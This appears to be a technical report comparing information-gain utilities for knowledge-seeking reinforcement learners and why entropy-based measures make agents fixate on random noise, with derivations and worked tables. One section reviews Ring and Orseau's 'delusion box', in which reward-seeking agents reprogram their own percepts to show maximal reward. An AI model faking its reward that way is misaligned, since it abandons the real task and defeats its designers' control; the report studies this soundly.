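# Which information-gain measures make an agent seek unlearnable noise

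## Agents that seek knowledge, and the problem of the random screen

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high total reward, where reward is a number it receives at each step. Normally someone outside the agent sets the reward, for example by giving points in a game or a penalty for bumping into a wall. Such reward is often rare, and since about 1990 researchers have built agents that also compute an intrinsic reward for themselves, based on what they learn about their surroundings. A knowledge-seeking agent has only this intrinsic reward, so its behaviour depends entirely on how its designer measures learning.

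Some obvious ways of rewarding an agent for seeking knowledge go wrong, and the standard illustration is a screen of static. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) compares two situations for an agent that sees through a camera. In the dark, its input never changes, so there is nothing to learn. In front of a screen full of white noise, every frame is unpredictable and so carries a great deal of information in Claude Shannon's sense, which measures information by improbability, but there is still nothing to learn. A reward for predictable input would send the agent into the dark, and a reward for Shannon information would keep it at the screen indefinitely. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) uses the same screen to separate information from knowledge. An agent that wanted only information would find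 the static fascinating, even though it contains no regularity that any agent could come to know.

Researchers use the term "noisy TV" for a source of endless random input in an agent's environment. Finding out which measures of learning lead an agent to watch it takes both mathematics and experiments.

### One pixel and two hypotheses

*AIXIjs*, a website by Aslanides with running demonstrations of such agents, gives the usual definitions of the Bayesian terms that the theory uses. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is everything that reaches it from its environment. A hypothesis is a candidate environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history of actions and percepts. In a simple example, the percept is the colour of a single pixel, white or black, and the agent considers just two hypotheses. Under "stuck", the pixel is always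 white, and under "static", it is white or black with probability 1/2 each, whatever came before. These two hypotheses make up the agent's model class, written M.

The prior is the set of weights the agent gives the hypotheses before it looks, here 1/2 each. The agent's overall prediction is the mixture ξ, the average of the hypotheses' predictions using these weights. It gives white a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. When the pixel appears, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the percept and dividing by the probability the mixture gave it. A white pixel raises the weight of "stuck" from 1/2 to 2/3, and a black pixel lowers it to zero. The new weights are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next step.

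The rest of this report relies mainly on Shannon entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0 bits, and the mixture's prediction of 3/4 white and 1/4 black has about 0.81 bits. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far one distribution is from another. Between prior and posterior, it is the average of log₂(posterior/prior) over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. By this measure, the black pixel moves the agent's beliefs by 1 bit and the white pixel by only 0.08 bits.

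*Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) proposed this divergence as a natural measure of how much information a piece of data contains, because it captures the data's effect on the observer. The earlier *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2009) called the same effect "surprise". Under this definition, an observation that does not change the observer's beliefs is not surprising, however rare it is.

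### Noise and model uncertainty

The 0.81 bits of entropy in the first pixel have two sources. One is the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. This is model uncertainty (many papers write "epistemic uncertainty"), and data can reduce it. The other is irreducible noise, or "aleatoric uncertainty", which would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. It is 0 bits if the pixel is stuck and 1 bit if it is static, so it averages half a bit. Subtracting this average leaves 0.31 bits, which is exactly the expected information gain, the average amount by which the agent expects its next percept to change its beliefs: 3/4 × 0.08 + 1/4 × 1 ≈ 0.31.

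If the first pixel is black, the agent becomes certain that the screen shows static. Every later pixel then has a full bit of entropy, more than the first pixel had, but cannot change the agent's beliefs. An agent that seeks entropy should therefore keep watching, while one that seeks changes in its beliefs should leave.

What counts as irreducible noise depends on the learner, though. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of the digits of π. A short program computes them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited window of previous digits predicts the next one no better than chance. The digits are therefore noise to that learner, but not to one whose model class includes the program.

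### Why theorists wanted such an agent

Interest in knowledge as a goal in its own right came partly from dissatisfaction with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it describes how a reward-seeking agent would act with unlimited computation. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards. His alternative agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely.

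A worse defect of rewards is that an agent may find a way to produce them itself. Ring and Orseau modelled this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and its environment and can rewrite percepts before they reach the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act on the environment and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, and Ring and Orseau examine which kinds of agent would reprogram it.

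A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its percept, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward, 1, forever. Ring and Orseau derived a threshold for this switch. If the agent expects a reward of r per step without the box, it will switch to the box by the time the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 1/2. Similarly, an agent with a goal defined on its observations has the box show the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that earns utility for correct predictions has the box show something predictable, and so stops observing the world.

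Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, or at least does not use it consistently. Its utility is higher when its prior gave its history of percepts a lower probability, so it does best by ruling out as many candidate environments as it can. From the output of a program it wrote itself, the agent can learn at most that its environment has a delusion box. To find out which such environment it is in, it has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau argued this informally and did not prove it. Their argument concerns an idealised agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expected the learning agent to converge to the same behaviour.

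The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, interviewed Orseau in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. His general argument was that, unlike reward, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. He suspected, though he was not completely sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

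### Noise as counterfeit knowledge

That argument is sound for anything the agent composes itself, but it does not cover random events. An agent can decide to toss a coin without knowing how it will land, or point its camera at a television showing static without knowing what the next frame will be. So perhaps an agent could fake knowledge by supplying itself with noise.

The 2011 agent could get stuck watching a random screen. Ring and Orseau describe it as choosing actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs. Every hypothesis in its model class is a deterministic program, which fixes the percepts once the actions are given, so none of them represents the screen as random. The agent can only treat static as the output of some long program it has not yet identified. Each random pixel rules out roughly half of the remaining programs, by weight, so by its own measure the agent always gains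 information from the screen. Orseau conceded the point in the MIRI interview, saying that the agent works only in deterministic environments and that elsewhere it may stare at a detuned TV for ever, which one could well call "self-delusion".

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) added hypotheses like "static" to the model class and defined a new agent, KL-KSA, whose utility comes from changes in its beliefs. They showed that this agent does not treat noise as information. Both changes are necessary, because an agent that accepts random hypotheses but still gets utility from improbable percepts would keep gaining a bit of utility per pixel in the example above, long after it was certain that the pixel was static. Later papers therefore distinguish three knowledge-seeking agents: Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA, which get their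 utility from improbable percepts, and KL-KSA.

### The same problem in neural networks, 1990 to 1995

Schmidhuber had encountered the problem of the random screen two decades earlier, in more practical work. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) presented his first design for a curious agent, which combined two learning systems. A world model predicted the next input, and a controller chose the actions and received intrinsic reward in proportion to the model's prediction error. Large errors were supposed to show where the model had something to learn. As the model learned, its errors would shrink, and the controller would get "bored" and move on.

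In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), Schmidhuber wrote that this scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor improves wherever its error is high, which isn't true where the environment is random. He had already made this point in his second paper of 1991, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, where he wrote that the controller will settle on the inherently unpredictable parts of the world and keep receiving reward there, although the model can't be expected to improve.

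Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward expected improvement instead of error. An extra module estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate. When the agent watches static, the estimate soon settles at "unreliable", so the reward disappears. Schmidhuber reported a test in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. This is decent evidence that rewarding improvement helps. But the test didn't include the older controller, which sought error, so it didn't show experimentally that such a controller gets stuck on noise.

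Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, then brought in information theory. Their agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and receives reward for how far the latest observation shifts the estimates. They tried three ways to measure the shift, one of them the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new estimate and the old. (These are distributions over the next state, not over hypotheses, so the reward is a relative of KL-KSA's utility and not the same thing.)

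The first test world had ten states and ten actions. Nine of the states were deterministic. In the tenth, every action led to any of the ten states with equal probability, which makes it a small version of the noisy TV. The agent learned to reach the tenth state as quickly as possible from every other state.

This was the right choice here, because the agent did not know the probabilities in the tenth state and had little to learn anywhere else. The agent took a while to discover this. After 1,024 steps, the total divergence between estimated and true probabilities was 67.73 for the version that used entropy differences and 2.97 for random exploration. After 262,144 steps, it was 0.35 for the entropy version and 1.07 for random exploration. Each further visit to the random state changed the estimates less. In the version that rewards the plain change in the probabilities, the reward falls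 roughly as one over the number of visits. A reward for information gain therefore attracts an agent to an unfamiliar random source, but the reward shrinks the longer the agent stays.

### Two meanings of "squared"

The word "square" causes confusion because the two traditions use it differently. In the theory of knowledge-seeking agents, it refers to probabilities. Square-KSA's utility is −ξ(e), the negative of the probability that the mixture ξ gave to the percept e. Aslanides notes that the name comes from the average of this utility, in which each probability appears squared. In deep learning, "squared" nearly always refers to squaring the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and observed values. Schmidhuber was already using squared errors in 1991.

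Square-KSA's utility and a reward based on squared prediction error can differ greatly on the same static. For example, one pixel might be 0 or 1 at random, and another 0 or 255 at random. Once Square-KSA knows the probabilities, its utility is −1/2 for either pixel, because it does not depend on the pixel values. A network's best prediction is the midpoint, which gives a squared error of 0.25 for the first pixel and about 16,256 for the second. Raising the screen's contrast this much multiplies the prediction-error reward by 65,025 without changing Square-KSA's utility.

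## What each measure pays for one random observation

Shannon-KSA, Square-KSA and KL-KSA hold the same beliefs, update them by the same rule and plan with the same search. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that in code these agents differ from an ordinary reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in the utility function. Any difference in how they respond to static must therefore come from the utility function, and a page of algebra is enough to find it for a single percept.

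### Three utilities and their averages

Let w(ν) be the weight of hypothesis ν before the percept arrives, and ν(e) the probability that ν gives to percept e. The mixture's prediction is then ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over the model class. (All of these depend on the history so far and on the action under consideration, which the notation leaves out.) Ent stands for Shannon entropy, and logarithms have base 2. After percept e, the agents receive the following utilities:

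- Shannon-KSA: −log ξ(e)
- Square-KSA: −ξ(e)
- KL-KSA: Ent(w) − Ent(w | e), the entropy of its beliefs before the percept minus their entropy afterwards

An agent must choose its action before it knows the percept e, so it compares actions by their average utility. It doesn't know the true probabilities, so it takes this average under the mixture ξ, its best forecast. For Shannon-KSA, the average is −Σ ξ(e) log ξ(e), the predictive entropy Ent(ξ). For Square-KSA, it is −Σ ξ(e)². If ξ is uniform over n percepts, these equal log n and −1/n. Both increase with n, so both agents prefer actions whose outcomes they cannot predict.

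Aslanides plotted the utilities of Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA against a percept's probability, ξ(e). Where ξ(e) is above 1/2, the two curves differ by roughly a constant. As ξ(e) approaches zero, Square-KSA's utility rises towards its upper limit of 0, while Shannon-KSA's grows without bound.

### From a fall in entropy to a divergence

KL-KSA's average takes more work, since its utility is a difference of entropies and contains no Kullback-Leibler divergence at all. The steps below follow Aslanides's derivation, rearranged to treat one hypothesis at a time. Averaged over percepts, the contribution of hypothesis ν to the fall in entropy is

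Σ ξ(e) w(ν | e) log w(ν | e) − w(ν) log w(ν),

where the sum runs over percepts. The last term stands outside the sum because it is the same for every percept and the ξ(e) add up to 1.

Bayes' rule gives w(ν | e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e), so ξ(e) w(ν | e) equals w(ν) ν(e). Substituting this gives

w(ν) Σ ν(e) log w(ν | e) − w(ν) log w(ν).

The ν(e) also add up to 1, so log w(ν) can move inside the sum:

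w(ν) Σ ν(e) log [w(ν | e) / w(ν)].

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio of posterior to prior is ν(e) / ξ(e), which leaves

w(ν) Σ ν(e) log [ν(e) / ξ(e)] = w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ).

Adding up the hypotheses gives the expected information gain, Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ).

The weights in this formula are the agent's weights before it receives the percept e. Aslanides and colleagues print the formula with weights conditioned on e, but that can't be right, because the formula already averages over every possible e.

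The divergence now compares predictions about the next percept, whereas the agent's utility concerned beliefs about hypotheses. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) identify the expected gain as the mutual information between the hypothesis and the percept. Mutual information is symmetric, so on average a percept reveals as much about which hypothesis is true as knowing the true hypothesis would reveal about the percept.

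We can check this with the earlier pixel, which is either stuck on white or showing static. With equal weights, the mixture predicts white with probability 3/4. The "stuck" prediction diverges from the mixture's by log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits, and the "static" prediction by about 0.21 bits. The average is 0.31 bits, as before.

### Separating the noise from the gain

Expanding the divergence connects KL-KSA's average to Shannon-KSA's:

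KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log ν(e) − Σ ν(e) log ξ(e).

The first sum is −Ent(ν). To average the second over the hypotheses, replace ν(e) with its average, which is ξ(e) by definition. The second part then becomes −Σ ξ(e) log ξ(e), or Ent(ξ). So

Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) Ent(ν),

which rearranges to

predictive entropy = average entropy of the hypotheses + expected information gain.

The average entropy of the hypotheses is the agent's estimate of the irreducible noise. Shannon-KSA maximises the whole left-hand side, and KL-KSA maximises only the last term. The same identity is also widely used outside research on knowledge-seeking agents. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes it as the most common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification, where a program assigns inputs to categories.

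Suppose that every hypothesis with positive weight gives the next percept the same distribution. Their average is then that distribution too, so ν(e) = ξ(e) for each of them. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by ν(e) / ξ(e), which is 1, so the agent's beliefs don't change. The gain is therefore zero for every possible percept, not only on average. Conversely, the expected gain is zero only if all hypotheses with positive weight agree, because a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions.

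The expected information gain from an observation is zero if all the agent's hypotheses predict the same probabilities for it, even if they differ about everything else. For example, an agent that is certain a screen shows static has zero expected gain from the next frame, even if it has no idea what is in the next room.

A value of zero makes KL-KSA indifferent to noise, but doesn't make it avoid noise. It assigns 0 bits to both a frame of known static and a view of a blank, familiar wall, so it might look at either if nothing else is available. Adding known, unrelated static to an observation of something unfamiliar doesn't change the observation's value to KL-KSA, whereas Shannon-KSA would prefer the version with static.

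KL-KSA will not give up something it could learn for the sake of the static or perfect predictability. Orseau and colleagues showed that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Orseau also told MIRI that an agent whose only goal was to predict its future could jump into a trap where every observation is the same, but a knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to do so.

A utility's absolute value can matter as well as the ranking it produces. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, switches between collecting reward and exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as exploring whenever the information it could gain within its planning horizon exceeds a threshold that shrinks towards zero over time. If the agent used predictive entropy instead of information gain, a permanent source of noise within reach would keep the value above the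 threshold, and the agent would never return to collecting reward.

### A known source of 256 symbols and an unexplored cell

Suppose an agent can look at either a noise source or an unexplored cell. The source emits one of 256 symbols, each with probability 1/256, like a pixel of static with 256 shades of grey. The agent already knows these probabilities. (If it did not, even KL-KSA would have something to learn from the source at first.) The cell is equally likely to be either of two types. Each type has its own fixed appearance, so a single look reveals which type the cell is.

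For the source, the mixture and every hypothesis assign probability 1/256 to each symbol. Predictive entropy is log 256 = 8 bits, all of it noise, and the sum of squared probabilities is 256 × (1/256)² = 1/256. For the cell, the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to each appearance, but each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to one of them. Predictive entropy is 1 bit, none of it noise, and the sum of squared probabilities is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

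| Agent | Average utility | Known source | Unexplored cell | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon-KSA | Ent(ξ) | 8 bits | 1 bit | Source |
| Square-KSA | −Σ ξ(e)² | −1/256 | −1/2 | Source |
| KL-KSA | Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) | 0 bits | 1 bit | Cell |

Shannon-KSA would leave the source for an observation that revealed nine such cells at once, since that yields 9 bits. But it would prefer a source with 1,024 equally likely symbols, which yields 10 bits. This is essentially Aslanides's general argument that Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA fail in random environments, because they value a noise generator with enough equally likely symbols above anything there is to discover. He also built a small grid world with a noisy tile to show the effect in simulation.

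Square-KSA's ceiling limits how much an agent would give up for noise with more symbols. Doubling the number of symbols from 256 to 512 raises its average utility by only 0.002, while Shannon-KSA's rises by a full bit. But the ceiling doesn't help when the agent chooses between two single observations, because only their ranking matters. The 256-symbol source ranks above any observation with fewer than 256 possible outcomes, however much the agent could learn from that observation.

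Under KL-KSA, the information gain from the source remains zero whatever the size of its alphabet, even with a million symbols. Where there is something to learn, the expected gain from one percept cannot exceed Ent(w), the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

### Why deterministic hypotheses hide the difference

In a deterministic model class, every ν(e) is either 0 or 1, so each hypothesis has zero entropy and the noise term disappears. Predictive entropy then equals expected information gain, and Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have the same average utility for every action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two value functions are equal in this case.

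The agreement also holds for single percepts if one measures the realised gain by the divergence from prior to posterior. A percept eliminates every hypothesis that predicted something else. The remaining hypotheses had a total prior weight of ξ(e), so each one's weight grows by a factor of 1/ξ(e). The divergence is therefore −log ξ(e), which is exactly Shannon-KSA's utility, so less probable percepts are more informative in such a class.

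This no longer holds once the class includes noisy hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues point out that an intermediate value of ξ(e) can then come from either the weights w(ν) or the values ν(e), and ξ(e) alone is not enough to tell which.

For example, two agents might each observe one symbol from the 256-symbol source. The first has a single hypothesis, that all symbols are equally likely. The second has 256 equally weighted hypotheses, each assigning probability 1 to a different symbol. Both mixtures are uniform, so Shannon-KSA's utility is the same for both agents whatever symbol appears, and so is Square-KSA's. But the expected information gain is 0 bits for the first agent and 8 bits for the second. So no function of the mixture ξ alone can be zero on known noise and positive whenever there is something to learn. A utility that does both has to use the separate hypotheses.

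In principle this makes the agent no harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, found the same computability bounds for ideal entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents with a finite planning horizon. For both, a program can approach a nearly optimal policy through a series of guesses, but it cannot tell when the guesses have become good enough. This classification is very coarse, though, and on an actual computer individual hypotheses may be much harder to represent than a single overall prediction.

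The two agents coincide only if the model class is deterministic. A deterministic world is not enough. This may explain why Orseau told MIRI that he expected the 2013 agent to behave better than his 2011 one even in deterministic environments, for example by not concentrating on one source of information for too long. If both agents had the same deterministic hypotheses, they would value the same information equally, so any such improvement presumably comes from the wider model class.

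*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives an apparent counterexample with two actions, α and β, and two equally likely environments that can end without producing a percept. After α, one environment produces a 0 with probability 1/10, the other produces a 1 with probability 1/10, and each otherwise ends. After β, both produce a 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise end. Only α can help the agent tell the environments apart. Yet the entropy-seeking value, summed over the two percepts, is about 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent picks β and learns nothing.

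These environments count as deterministic only because the sum leaves out the possibility of ending. Treating the ending as a third percept makes both environments random, and the usual identity then applies. Action α has 0.47 bits of noise and a gain of 0.1 bits, while β has 1 bit of noise and no gain. So the agent makes the familiar mistake of choosing the noisier action.

### The same subtraction with squares

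Squares allow the same separation, through the rule that a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For a single percept e, the mean of ν(e) over the hypotheses is ξ(e), so the average of [ν(e) − ξ(e)]² is the average of ν(e)² minus ξ(e)². Summing over percepts and rearranging gives

1 − Σ ξ(e)² = average of [1 − Σ ν(e)²] + average of Σ [ν(e) − ξ(e)]²,

where the averages run over hypotheses, weighted by w.

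The left-hand side is the Gini impurity of ξ, the probability that two independent draws from ξ differ. It equals Square-KSA's average utility plus 1, and adding the same constant to every action's utility does not change which action the agent prefers. The first term on the right is the average impurity of the hypotheses, which is the noise. The second is the squared spread of their predictions around the mixture. For the stuck-or-static pixel, the left-hand side is 3/8 and the terms on the right are 1/4 and 1/8.

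If an agent's utility were the squared spread alone, the known source would give it 0, since all hypotheses agree there. The unexplored cell would give it 1/2, because each hypothesis differs from the mixture by 1/2 on both appearances, and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This agent would choose the cell, as KL-KSA does. Shannon-KSA chooses the source even though it uses a logarithm. The protection from noise therefore comes from subtracting the noise term, whether the measure uses a logarithm or a square.

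The choice between them does affect which discoveries an agent prefers. For example, an agent might face two cells, both deterministic once it knows their type. The first has two equally likely types, and the second has four, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second offers more to learn when measured in bits (1.36 against 1), but the first offers slightly more when measured by squared spread (0.5 against 0.48). Neither preference looks like an error, since both cells contain something to learn.

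### A general form from proper scoring rules

Logarithmic and squared penalties are both examples of scoring rules, which forecasters developed to evaluate predictions. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the probabilities they announced and what then happened. The rule is proper if announcing their true beliefs always minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if announcing anything else gives a higher one.

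The log score penalizes an outcome e by −log ξ(e). This is also Shannon-KSA's utility, so that agent in effect looks for places where its own forecasts will score badly. The Brier score takes the difference between each outcome's forecast probability and 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, then adds up the squares of these differences. Its expected value under the agent's own forecast is 1 − Σ ξ(e)², which is Square-KSA's average utility plus 1.

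The match with the Brier score holds only on average. Used on its own as a penalty, −ξ(e) is not proper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome. This is not a problem for Square-KSA, which uses ξ to evaluate its actions and does not choose its forecasts to improve a score.

Hofman and colleagues derive both decompositions from a general property of proper scoring rules. A forecaster's expected penalty splits into a part that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true probabilities and a part that comes from not knowing them. Averaged over the agent's hypotheses, the first part is the noise and the second is the improvement the agent could expect from learning which hypothesis is true. When all hypotheses give the same forecast, learning which is true would not change it, so the second part is zero under any proper scoring rule.

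For strictly proper rules, this avoidable part is an average of Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes Kullback-Leibler divergence and squared distance. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) shows that the mixture belongs in the formula because the average prediction has the smallest expected divergence from the hypotheses of any single prediction. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds a specification term to the decomposition, alongside the epistemic one. With the Brier score, both terms are variances of predictions, summed over the possible outcomes.

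A measure that ignores noise can still be a poor measure of learning, as the zero-one score shows. It penalises a forecaster by 1 if the outcome it considered most likely does not occur, and by 0 otherwise. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. For the stuck-or-static pixel, the best guess is white, and the expected penalty under the mixture is 1/4. Knowing the true hypothesis would leave the average penalty at 1/4, because white is as good a guess as any even under "static". The avoidable part of the penalty is therefore zero, so an agent using this measure would have no reason to look at a pixel from which it could gain 0.31 bits.

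Ignoring differences that would not change the most likely label can still be useful, because a classifier only has to get that label right. Hofman and colleagues tested the measures on active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled, and the zero-one version, which ignores those differences, consistently did better than the others. Mutual information did best at another task, recognising inputs unlike those in the training data.

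The hypotheses can also be compared with one another instead of with their mixture. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, imagine an agent that picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and predicts with it. Its avoidable penalty is the average divergence between pairs of hypotheses, which is also zero when they all agree. With squares, the pairwise version is twice the squared spread. With logarithms, it can be infinite, because a hypothesis that rules out a percept is infinitely far from one that allows it. This happens for both the pixel and the cell. Comparing with the mixture avoids this, since the mixture never rules out anything that a hypothesis with positive weight allows.

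The logarithm does have two advantages. First, mutual information is symmetric, so the spread of the predictions equals the expected movement of the agent's beliefs. Squares lack this property. For the pixel, the squared spread of predictions is 1/8, while the expected squared change in the two weights is 1/6. Second, Sun and colleagues prove that the expected gain from a series of actions is the sum of the expected gains at each step, so an agent can plan ahead one step at a time. They warn that this need not hold for other measures.

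### Realised gain and expected gain

So far "gain" has meant two quantities, which are equal on average but can differ after a particular percept. One is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is how Aslanides defines KL-KSA's utility, and the other is the divergence from prior to posterior. The divergence is never negative, but the fall in entropy is negative if a surprising percept leaves the agent less certain than before.

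An agent observes a pixel that is either "mostly white", showing white 9 times in 10, or "mostly black", showing white 1 time in 10. The agent gives "mostly white" a probability of 0.9, so the entropy of its beliefs is 0.47 bits. If the pixel comes up black, Bayes' rule moves both probabilities to 1/2, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The agent has lost 0.53 bits if information gain is measured by the fall in entropy, but gained 0.74 bits if it is measured by the divergence of the new beliefs from the old, because its beliefs have moved a long way. If the pixel comes up white, the agent becomes more confident, so the entropy falls by 0.37 bits, and the divergence is 0.10 bits.

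The mixture gives white a probability of 0.82 and black 0.18. Under these probabilities, the expected fall in entropy is 0.82 × 0.37 − 0.18 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21 bits, and the expected divergence is also 0.21 bits.

The fall in entropy and the divergence have the same average under the agent's own mixture. Subtracting the fall in entropy from the divergence leaves Σ [w(ν) − w(ν | e)] log w(ν), summed over hypotheses. Sun and colleagues show that the posterior weights, averaged over percepts under the mixture, equal the prior weights. The bracket therefore averages to zero for every hypothesis, and so does the whole difference. An agent that plans by averaging under its mixture will make the same choices with either measure. On known noise the two agree even without averaging, because beliefs do not change and both measures are zero.

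Over several steps, the realised changes in entropy and the realised divergences can add up to different totals. If the pixel above shows white and then black, the agent returns to its original weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The two changes in entropy add up to zero, but the two divergences add up to 0.28 bits. Sun and colleagues illustrated this on a larger scale, with 1,000 random samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of the one-step divergences grew steadily, while the divergence between the current beliefs and the original prior went up and down, and the gap between the two became large. They therefore caution against adding realised gains together like ordinary rewards. The sum has a clear meaning only as an expectation, while the agent is planning ahead.

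The difference could also matter for an agent that learns from the utilities it receives instead of calculating expectations from its model. Its percepts follow the true probabilities, which may be far from the mixture's. If the pixel is in fact "mostly black", the agent receives an average of −0.44 bits from the first percept under the entropy measure and +0.67 bits under the divergence. The entropy measure would therefore at first discourage the agent from looking at the pixel it was confidently wrong about.

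## How long a random source can pay an ideal information-gain agent

KL-KSA gains nothing from noise whose probabilities it already knows, but it doesn't yet know the probabilities for an unfamiliar screen. An agent can learn how often a coin lands heads by watching the tosses, even though it can't predict the next toss of a fair coin. An ideal information-gain agent therefore watches a new source of noise for a while. How long it watches depends mainly on how many unknown numbers describe the source and on the agent's prior beliefs about them.

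### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose each hypothesis is a bias θ, the probability that the coin lands heads, and the prior is uniform over θ from 0 to 1. The hypotheses now form a continuum, so integrals replace the sums over M, but predictive entropy is still the noise plus the expected gain. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

By symmetry, the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, so its predictive entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. The noise is the entropy of a coin toss, averaged over all biases:

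∫ [−θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] dθ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This leaves an expected gain of 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats.

For later tosses, Sun and colleagues give an exact formula. Their agent keeps a count for each possible outcome. With a uniform prior every count starts at 1, and each observation adds 1 to the count of whatever occurred. If the counts are n₁ to n_S and add up to n, the expected gain from the next observation is

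ln n − ψ(n + 1) − Σ (nₛ/n) [ln nₛ − ψ(nₛ + 1)],

where the sum runs over outcomes and ψ is the digamma function, for which ψ(n + 1) is roughly ln n + 1/(2n). With both counts at 1, this gives the same 0.193 nats. After 50 heads and 50 tails, both counts are 51 and the expected gain is 0.0049 nats, about a fortieth of what it was. By then the agent is fairly sure that the bias lies within 0.1 of 1/2, and hypotheses that close together make nearly the same prediction.

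At the same point, Shannon-KSA's average utility is 0.693 nats and Square-KSA's is −1/2, the same as before the first toss. A squared measure does no worse than a logarithmic one once the noise term is removed, since the squared spread of the hypotheses' predictions falls from 1/6 to 0.0049.

After n tosses, the next one is worth roughly 1/(2n) nats. This amount shrinks towards zero, but Sun and colleagues point out that the expected total from this coin grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of tosses. It is 1.90 nats after 100 tosses, 4.19 after 10,000 and 6.49 after a million. Shannon-KSA would expect about 500,000 nats from the same million tosses.

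### A screen with 256 shades of grey

A pixel of static with 256 shades has 255 unknown probabilities, since all 256 must add up to 1, while the coin has one. With a uniform prior over all distributions (a uniform Dirichlet prior), the first look has a predictive entropy of 5.55 nats and an expected gain of 0.42 nats. After n looks, for large n, the expected gain from the next look is about 255/(2n) nats.

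The table gives the average utility of one more look, in nats, if every outcome has occurred equally often so far.

| Looks so far | Coin, KL-KSA | Coin, Shannon-KSA | Pixel, KL-KSA | Pixel, Shannon-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.42 | 5.55 |
| 256 | 0.0019 | 0.693 | 0.23 | 5.55 |
| 2,560 | 0.0002 | 0.693 | 0.045 | 5.55 |
| 25,600 | 0.00002 | 0.693 | 0.0049 | 5.55 |

The agent must look at the pixel 25,600 times before its expected information gain from another look falls to what it was for the coin after 100 tosses. Each tenfold increase in observations adds about 294 nats to the expected total information gain from the pixel, and 1.15 nats to the total from the coin.

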